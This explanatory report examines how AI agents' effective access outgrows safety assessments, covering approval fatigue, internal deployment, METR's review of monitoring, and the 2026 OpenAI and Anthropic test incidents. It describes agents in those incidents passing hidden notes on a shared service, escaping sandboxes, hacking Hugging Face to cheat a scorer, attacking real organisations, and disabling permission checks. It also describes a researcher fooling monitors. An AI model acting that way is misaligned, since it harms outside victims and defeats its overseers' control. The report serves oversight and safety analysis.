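Newer products can enforce some limits that users state in conversation. Claude Code's classifier blocks actions that a user has ruled out, for example by writing "don't push". But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a written deny rule, which applies in every mode.

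### How product developers limit their agents

Developers who build agents for customers often narrow what the agent can do. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. Each developer chose one risk their team had tried to reduce, then described its causes, its consequences and the team's controls.

| Limit | Developers | How they did it |
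|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 7 of 35 | Users confirm, approve or revise actions, such as running a delete function |
| Tools and surroundings | 8 of 35 | Narrowly defined tools, or only actions that someone can reverse |
| Goals | 5 of 35 | Easier or narrower tasks, with human checks during long ones |
| Adaptability | 15 of 35 | Fixed workflows, hard-coded steps or restricted response formats |
| Access to data and tools | 9 of 35 | The agent gets only its user's data permissions, or can't combine certain tools |

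One team prevented its agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search, because the agent could have sent the data to Google Search, which was not approved to receive it. Neither tool creates this risk alone. Another developer replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow, which makes behaviour easier to assess because the agent has fewer untested ways to act.

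Seventeen of the developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls also relied on language models, and ten had trouble assessing the risks. Twelve described a trade-off between controls and performance. One said that the more they limited an agent's tools, the less value it had. This gives a team a reason to loosen the limits later.

The counts cover only what people mentioned in an interview about one risk, so the other 28 developers may also have used human approval somewhere. All the developers interviewed worked for one company and had experience reducing such risks, so developers in general may do less to reduce them. The study also didn't track whether the products' limits lasted.

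### Whether fewer approvals are safer

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor all argue that asking for permission too often makes people stop reading the requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so careful reviewers could also approve nearly all of them. To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

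The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so adding human review would have helped very little, raising the total to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a programmer protecting a company's data. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent work for longer. But the testers' catch rate fell during sessions, which supports the idea that repeated requests wear people down. An assessment that treats human approval as a reliable check may therefore be as mistaken as Boeing was about how pilots would react.

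Anthropic compared real-world sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic acknowledges that automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully, and it still recommends human review of important changes to live systems. In its February study, the company opposed rules that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The experiment supports this argument for long sessions full of routine requests. It provides less evidence about a rule that requires approval only for a few serious actions, since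 people might read those requests more carefully.

The experiment also held the number of dangerous commands constant. The testers missed 910 and the classifier missed 116, so at these rates automated review would let more dangerous commands through than the testers did only if the agent attempted about eight times as many. Longer sessions alone seem unlikely to cause that large an increase. But this calculation doesn't account for how much harm each command can do. If fewer interruptions encourage users to give the agent credentials for live systems, a single miss could do more harm than all the earlier ones combined.

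In automated review, a classifier checks each action against the user's request and a list of trusted services, which users and administrators can extend. It doesn't determine whether the agent should have all the access it has been given, so every action can pass while the agent's total access keeps growing. The classifier blocks some attempts by the agent to widen its own permissions, but a user can widen them at any time without having to reassess the agent's total access.

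When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code automatically suspends broad rules, such as the one for Python, so the commands they cover go to the classifier. It restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode. This removes some of the excess permission that users have built up for convenience, but it doesn't affect credentials or connected services.

People may also pay more attention to larger, less frequent decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many probably reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so this is only indirect evidence about safety. Still, it suggests that an occasional review of everything an agent can reach might get more careful attention than another request to run a command.

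## Agents at work inside AI companies

AI companies run coding agents on their own systems for work that includes the code, training runs and safety tests of their next models. This is internal deployment, an AI company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not the public can also use it. Customers and outside researchers start trying a model on the day of its public release. An employee can connect an agent to one more internal system without any public event, so outsiders rarely learn of the step unless the company tells them.

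In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that it routinely gives agents access that could take down an internal company service, which it would have "rejected out of hand" a year earlier. Anthropic divides the risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It credits better training and safeguards with reducing the chance, and accepts that the possible damage "only grows as capabilities and access expand". It still considers wide access worthwhile because agents now do work that once took a person or a team. That may be right, but it depends on the chance of failure falling faster than the possible damage rises, and an employee approving one more credential is unlikely to compare the two.

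Agents inside an AI company can also affect later models. Anthropic lists eight ways a misaligned model, roughly one that acts against its developers' principles, could contribute to a catastrophe. The list, which the commentator Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes weakening safety research, hiding flaws in code to help future misaligned models, and tampering with those models' training data. An agent that fixes bugs in a shop's website has no opportunity to do any of this.

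Companies' own commitments do not always cover internal use. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework to supplement its main safety policy, and Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, objects that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

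### METR's assessment of four companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, got an unusually close look at internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). The assessment covers the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the notes a model writes while it works through a problem). The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

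METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps working on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It split the question into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises the evidence.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Companies' accounts of internal use, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges | Agents finished software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
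| Motive: would they attempt harm? | Real incidents, some of which companies reported privately, and cheating in METR's own tests | On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish, or to appear to. METR knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios |
| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Information about monitoring, experiments on models' reasoning, and a test inside Anthropic | Monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and an agent could disable or fool it |

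METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months as models improved.

In the test inside Anthropic, a METR researcher spent several weeks posing as a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR found this reassuring because the most advanced models still had to reason in words to do hard tasks. This reassurance applies only when a person or software reads the agent's reasoning.

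*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's findings, describes internal agents as working with "broad permissions" on the research and infrastructure used to develop their successors. METR's executive summary gives more detail on the agents' abilities than on their access. It does not list the systems they could reach at each company or explain how staff granted access, so it would be a poor baseline for measuring how permissions grow.

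METR's assessment design still suits growing permissions better than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release. METR assessed whole companies and plans to do so again periodically, an approach it considers much more promising for assessing misalignment risks. A test of a model's abilities can give the same result whether staff later let the model read one repository or control every training run. Access, monitoring and staff habits depend on the company, and all of them can change between releases. A company assessment can also include models that are never released to the public.

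Periodic assessment leaves gaps between reviews. METR published its findings on 19 May, two months after the assessment window closed, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. An agent that gained broad new access in April could have had it for half a year before METR's next assessment.

METR also depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have quietly left the pilot before approving the release of its information. METR sometimes withheld an unflattering claim if it could not firmly defend the claim and the claim mattered little to its main conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, unlike in some earlier arrangements.

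### Why Anthropic raised its misalignment rating

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish periodic risk reports. The first, *Risk Report* (February 2026), treated sabotage by Anthropic's models as one of the main threats. The second, *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers the company's models as of 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

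Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models had taken harmful actions against real systems during tests. It thought its formal argument probably still supported "very low", but it had become less certain and raised the rating as a precaution. This was sensible because Anthropic had done little to anticipate such incidents in its argument, but it means the rating reflects both the argument and Anthropic's confidence in it.

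Mowshowitz was inclined to rate the risk "medium", but he doubts that anyone has strictly defined these terms. When an aircraft maker moves a failure from major to hazardous, the highest acceptable rate falls by a factor of 100. Without similar figures for Anthropic's ratings, an outsider cannot tell how much more risk "low" allows, or how much an agent's access would have to grow before the rating changed again.

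Anthropic also corrected its February rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, a platform where outside contractors gave feedback on its models had run without filters for requests about biological weapons. About 50,000 people had used it. The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But it had not considered the platform as a source of risk in February's report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar gaps it doesn't know about. Because the February assessment already didn't match the company's systems when it was published, comparing later changes with that baseline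 would not have revealed the problem.

The August report also covers an internal model Anthropic calls Model 2. It is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had offered to customers. Staff use both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, and Anthropic has no current plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

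When a company keeps a model internal, it loses the evidence that public use would provide. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. Model 2 cannot build up a public record like that. Anthropic's staff learn from their own use of it, but only about how it behaves with the access they have given it, and only where somebody is watching.

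Anthropic now reviews a new model before staff use it widely. It first deployed Model 2 on a limited basis, in settings with better controls. Because time is short at that stage, the review consists mostly of discussions among key staff, and most or all of the test evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. Mowshowitz welcomes the review but suggests that the main assessment should perhaps come before wide internal use, which may be the most dangerous period. Only a new model triggers the review, so it would not cover a broader credential that employees gave Model 2 later.

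### Agents that nobody was monitoring

Section 5.2.5 of the August report describes an accident involving agents, and a security blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the fullest account. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster (a large group of linked computers) that held very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI or covering it with automated monitoring.

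As part of the task, the main agent started sub-agents. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, it started them with permission checks switched off. The monitoring also did not cover them. One sub-agent deleted a large number of jobs (computing tasks submitted to a cluster).

Staff traced the missing jobs to the agents and shut the agents down. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Neither the blog post nor Mowshowitz's account gives the age of the instructions or how long the agents ran before the deletion.

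A reviewer who looked only at the employee's request would have seen one agent with one task. To determine the agent's effective access, the reviewer would also have had to consider every agent it could start and the instructions it would use to start them. Instructions that skip permission checks may be reasonable in an isolated test environment, but the same instructions become dangerous on a sensitive cluster.

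The way staff discovered the agents is weak evidence that Anthropic would notice other cases, because a mass deletion is hard to miss. A sub-agent that copied some data or altered a few lines of code might have left no visible sign. Monitoring is supposed to catch this less visible harm, and METR's confidence in monitoring depended on being able to read an agent's reasoning.

Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing the permission checks. When it published the report, its monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the sensitive clusters. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended monitoring to most other internal agent use. It was also building controls to prevent staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

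Anthropic did not have to disclose the case, and Mowshowitz credits it for doing so. He had expected mistakes at least as bad. Companies that publish less may have had similar accidents, so the disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors.

### An argument that depends on limited capabilities

In October, three METR staff examined Anthropic's case for the "low" rating, working only from the company's internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

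Their best guess was that the risk in July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

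Anthropic's own argument also relies on limits to what its models can do. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to plan and carry out harmful actions without revealing them in their reasoning or behaviour. The company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. It also acknowledges that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

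The limits of AI agents' abilities are becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged from the available evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. Axios reports that in August, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments because its most concrete task-based tests no longer showed improvements.

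One of Anthropic's newer tests measures how often a model can find the cause of a problem that the company's staff have already solved. It excludes problems that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, solved reliably. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%, so the test can still register improvement. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. The results support the view that capabilities were still limited in July, but the test measures skill at research, which may not match an agent's skill at concealing what it does.

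In November, METR reviewed a different part of the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress caused by automating the research. METR drew on much more non-public information for this review than Jurkovic and colleagues had for theirs.

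Outsiders cannot check most of that evidence. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which again assesses the company as a whole. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore knows that METR considers the risk low, but has little means of judging how close the models are to the point where METR would no longer consider it low.

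### What happens when access grows but the argument stays the same

Anthropic breaks each risk from misalignment into three factors, which it multiplies together:

expected harm = probability of a misaligned act × harm if it happens × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Evidence about a model's capabilities and behaviour bears mostly on the first factor. Suppose staff give an agent access to more valuable systems, where a misaligned act would do ten times as much harm. If the other factors stay the same, the expected harm is also ten times as large, even though the model has not changed. If monitoring is also worse, and the share of harm that gets through doubles from 10% to 20%, the expected harm is 20 times as large. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the factors for real agents.

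Broader access can also weaken the evidence that an agent is incapable of serious harm. METR judged that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment robust, but how much skill that takes depends on what the agent can already access. An agent that must break into a system before it can start unauthorised copies of itself needs to be a capable hacker. If staff have given it a credential for that system, it can skip the hardest part. A finding that an agent cannot do something therefore applies only to the permissions it had at the time, much as Boeing's original hazard class applied only to an MCAS that could move the stabilizer by 0.6°.

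Engineers chose a number for the MCAS limit and had to revise the software requirements to raise it. No one sets a comparable limit on a model's skill, which rises when the company trains a better model. Staff may have granted broad access months earlier, when the agents were less able to misuse it. A company that relies on its agents' limited capabilities for safety therefore has to reassess what they could do with all their permissions, including old ones, whenever it introduces a stronger model or grants new permissions.

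Limited capabilities do not protect against mistakes, either. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's misalignment analysis excludes sloppy code and honest errors, and the deleted jobs were probably one such error. A less capable agent may make more errors, and each one can do more damage if the agent has broad access. Even if Anthropic is right that its agents are too weak to carry out serious sabotage, its risk of accidents could still increase.

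This does not mean that the risk in July was high. METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in two parts of the report. Internal use also has some advantages over public release, because staff can try a new model where controls are strongest, see how it misbehaves and withdraw its access before any customer depends on it. But this works only if staff know what access each agent has, and they did not know this in the case of the deleted jobs.

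The "low" rating applied to Anthropic's agents and their access on 15 July, and Jurkovic and colleagues published their agreement with it 97 days later. They could not vouch for any access that staff had granted in the meantime. A nuclear operator can compare a proposed change with the plant's safety report. To check new access in the same way, Anthropic would need a record of what its agents could access on the day of the assessment, including through any other agents they could start.

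## The 2026 test incidents: agents with more access than their assessments assumed

A list of what agents can access goes out of date if they gain access that nobody granted. In 2026 this happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, during tests that both companies believed they had isolated from the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its agents had entered the systems of several real organisations.

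Before releasing a model, both companies test how well it can attack computer systems. They switch off the safeguards in customers' versions, because these would hide what the model can do, and rely on an isolated test environment to prevent harm. Such a test is safe only if the environment keeps the model contained, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The baseline therefore included isolation, and the safety argument stopped applying when isolation failed.

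### How OpenAI's agents gained a message board

OpenAI ran its research agents in sandboxes. Some had limited web access, others were supposed to have none, and most were supposed to work alone. They still needed software packages, which OpenAI let them download from a shared internal service. Many agents used the same credential for this service.

OpenAI reconstructed what happened next in a technical report. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent could not open. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but it left a file on the service. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, which turned the service into a message board.

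The agents could build this board without exploiting a flaw because the shared credential let them write files. OpenAI had given them permission to obtain software, but their effective access also let them communicate. No one had changed a setting since the agents started work, so a reviewer looking for new permissions would have found none.

By 26 May, some agents had also used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. At least one team therefore knew that agents were not separated from each other or kept offline, although the case for running them still depended on both conditions. OpenAI's account does not indicate that any rule required this team to stop the training or alert the people responsible for isolation.

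The model was changing too. Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and some agents earned rewards after going outside their limits, which made them more likely to do so again. OpenAI later found that agents probed the surrounding systems increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the July attack. Serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, also rose sharply.

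### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning the next day. Staff traced the scanning to the test, whose agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

This advice would make sense if they believed that nothing could leave the research environment, but the alert was evidence against that, and another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. Again, OpenAI describes no rule that required a pause or a new assessment, so the agents could continue unless someone decided to stop them.

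Boeing had similar evidence in June 2016, when a test pilot found MCAS working against him and a colleague decided this was not a safety issue. In both cases, staff noticed a system behaving in a way its assessment did not account for, and their judgement that day determined whether anyone looked further.

### The repair and the restart

The agents' heavy use made the package service fail late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July it rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, the software's developer. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

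These three days were OpenAI's best opportunity to reassess, because the tests had stopped and staff had proof that agents had taken over a service that isolation depended on. The staff who investigated the June alert had already identified the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know it existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI repaired the flaw it had found and again assumed that the environment would contain the agents. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but some of the agents came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the board and the unplanned internet access existed. Returning the service to its intended condition therefore did not restore the baseline, because the agents using it had changed. Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

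### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that started on 8 July. About 1,200 of them found the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

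Most of these agents were looking for a way to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents hoped that files at Hugging Face would help them fool the test's automated scorer. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

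The message board also in effect gave each agent more access than its own sandbox provided. When one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, it posted them for the others. An assessment of a single agent would miss this. As an illustration, if 10,000 agents work separately and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A small risk per agent can thus become a large one for the whole test, and if agents can share what they find, a single success may be enough for all of them.

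Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate its agents on 19 July, and it connected them to the intrusion on 20 July, about eight weeks after its staff had first seen agents using the message board and the internet.

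### OpenAI's explanation and its new rules

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident partly to the models cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from one another. The company also blames gaps in its safeguards. Its software for detecting signs of misbehaviour in models' reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these tests, where the agents had fewer safeguards than usual.

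OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, the estimate is better evidence that it would catch a repeat than that it would catch a new kind of incident.

The company acknowledges that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Its plan includes several rules about when to stop:

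- OpenAI will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
- Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.
- The company will specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- Software must monitor the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and tests where they use tools.

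Under the 30-minute rule, staff who are unsure now need a reason to let a run continue. The June run continued because nobody judged a stop necessary. Staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so the rule would probably have required a pause if OpenAI had rated the alert as severe.

A pause would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI had already paused its tests and restarted them after misunderstanding what had gone wrong. The rule on restarting could help if whoever approves a restart must check the assumptions about isolation as well as the repair.

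OpenAI also stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. In late August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It has barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, even indirectly through another service, and is developing automated attacks to test its research environments regularly. OpenAI argues that checking security once is not enough because seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. This is another form of cumulative change, in which the systems around an agent change while its permissions stay the same.

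### What outsiders criticised

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. Earlier in August, Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked an outside company until Hugging Face went public about the breach. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

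METR's call for independent investigations matters here because outsiders have examined the agents much more closely than the decisions of OpenAI's staff. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand full transcripts, but their work did not cover the earlier training incidents, OpenAI's response or its planned fixes, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The account of what staff knew on 27 June and 7 July therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is fairly credible, since much of it reflects badly on the company, but outsiders cannot judge from it why the run continued.

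### Anthropic's tests with an open internet connection

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The earliest was in April.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the environments. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the agents could reach the internet without escaping from the test environment. Neither company knew about the open connection until the July review.

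In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude attacked the real company in four runs and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic found all three incidents by the day after it started looking, which suggests that regular reviews could have found them earlier. But its first search missed some runs that had internet access. When Anthropic gathered transcripts for METR in August, it discovered a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic found no further cases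 as serious as these four.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of transcripts does not give the probability that a model with an open connection and an instruction to attack will reach a real victim, so a low figure would not show that the risk was tiny. The wider set included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity tests, and the original 141,006 were runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

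Anthropic had carried out a large security review a few months earlier. In April it decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because staff were using so many autonomous agents, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic later said this effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. A broad reassessment can therefore leave an old assumption unexamined if it excludes the environment where that assumption matters.

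The company also found that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused some tests and now wants evaluators to verify isolation before every evaluation. Evaluators should also phrase limits as instructions, such as telling a model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no access. If that statement is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

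### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that Claude had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems it attacked were simulated. By September, the company had withdrawn part of this explanation. It concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task.

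The strongest evidence came from rerunning Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack about as readily. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that the environment was real. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the models said, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

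Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no indication of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic had never tested the models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits. The open connection created such a situation, so it undermined the evidence about how the models would behave as well as the evidence that they were contained.

### When the access was deliberate

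The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related incident on 4 August. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI has since ended that practice.

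Nine out of 43 is 21%, a much higher share than in Anthropic's review, though AISI counted a wider range of actions and all of its runs used one model. Here the testers knew about the access but wrongly expected the model to stay within the exercise while using it. A permission that becomes standard with weaker models can be dangerous with a stronger one, even if nobody widens it.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and avoided limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects and were much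 less serious than the earlier intrusions.

Web access can let an agent submit forms, make payments and send commands, even when it looks like permission only to read. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This blunt measure makes some tests less realistic, but it doesn't rely on the model respecting a limit. It covers only evaluations, although Claude had also taken unintended actions during other internal use.

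### Triggers that could have caught these cases

An agent's authority can grow without anyone approving a new permission. OpenAI's agents found new uses for a service they could already access, and a configuration error connected Anthropic's agents to the internet. A company that reassesses hazards only after approving a new permission would not have reassessed in either case. The table compares approval as a trigger for reassessment with three other triggers.

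| Trigger | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's misconfigured tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone approves a new permission | Would not have applied | Would not have applied | Would not have applied, because internet access was already standard |
| A check before the run finds more access than the assessment allows | Could have shown that agents could write to the shared service, but might have missed unknown flaws | Would probably have found the open connection | Would not have applied, because the access was planned |
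| Someone sees an agent acting outside its limits | Would have applied from late May | Would have applied only if someone had been watching | Would have applied after the first such action |
| A stronger model starts using the same environment | Would have applied | Would have applied | Would have applied |

Even when a trigger starts a reassessment, the people doing it can reach the wrong answer. Checking isolation before each run would have been the simplest way to prevent Anthropic's incidents, but less reliable at OpenAI, where agents exploited flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI needed a rule for what to do after learning that agents had gone outside their limits. Since new information reached different teams at different times, the rule also needed to specify whom to tell.

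### Whether these were only security faults

McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the incidents at both companies as containment failures. He argues that security practices known for three decades still determine the outcome. On this view, the companies needed better sandboxes and had little to learn about reassessing hazards.

Much of this is right. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Before July it had no report of an open connection, so a rule that relied on staff responding to known problems would not have helped, but ordinary network checks would have.

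The argument is weaker for OpenAI, because an unknown flaw explains how its agents first reached the internet but not why the tests continued after staff had seen them do it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't be enough as agents become more capable. A sandbox that has contained one model may not contain the next, so evidence that it is secure depends partly on which model was used to test it.

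An event labeled a security fault also still belongs in a hazard assessment. The angle-of-attack sensor on the Lion Air aircraft was faulty, but Boeing still had to work out what MCAS would do with a false reading. Similarly, a company that removes a model's safeguards for a test has to ask what the model could do if the sandbox failed. If OpenAI had classified that failure in advance, the staff who investigated the June alert could have consulted its severity class before deciding whether to let the run continue.

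## What lab safety frameworks treat as a reason to reassess

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy, known as a frontier safety framework, for judging whether their models could cause a catastrophe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations among the features these policies share, such as testing during training, before deployment and after deployment.

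The frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A new model is an obvious reason to test for that. But an agent's permissions can grow at any time, so whether the company then has to reassess depends on the exact wording of its framework's triggers for reassessment.

### Anthropic: scheduled reports and two extra triggers

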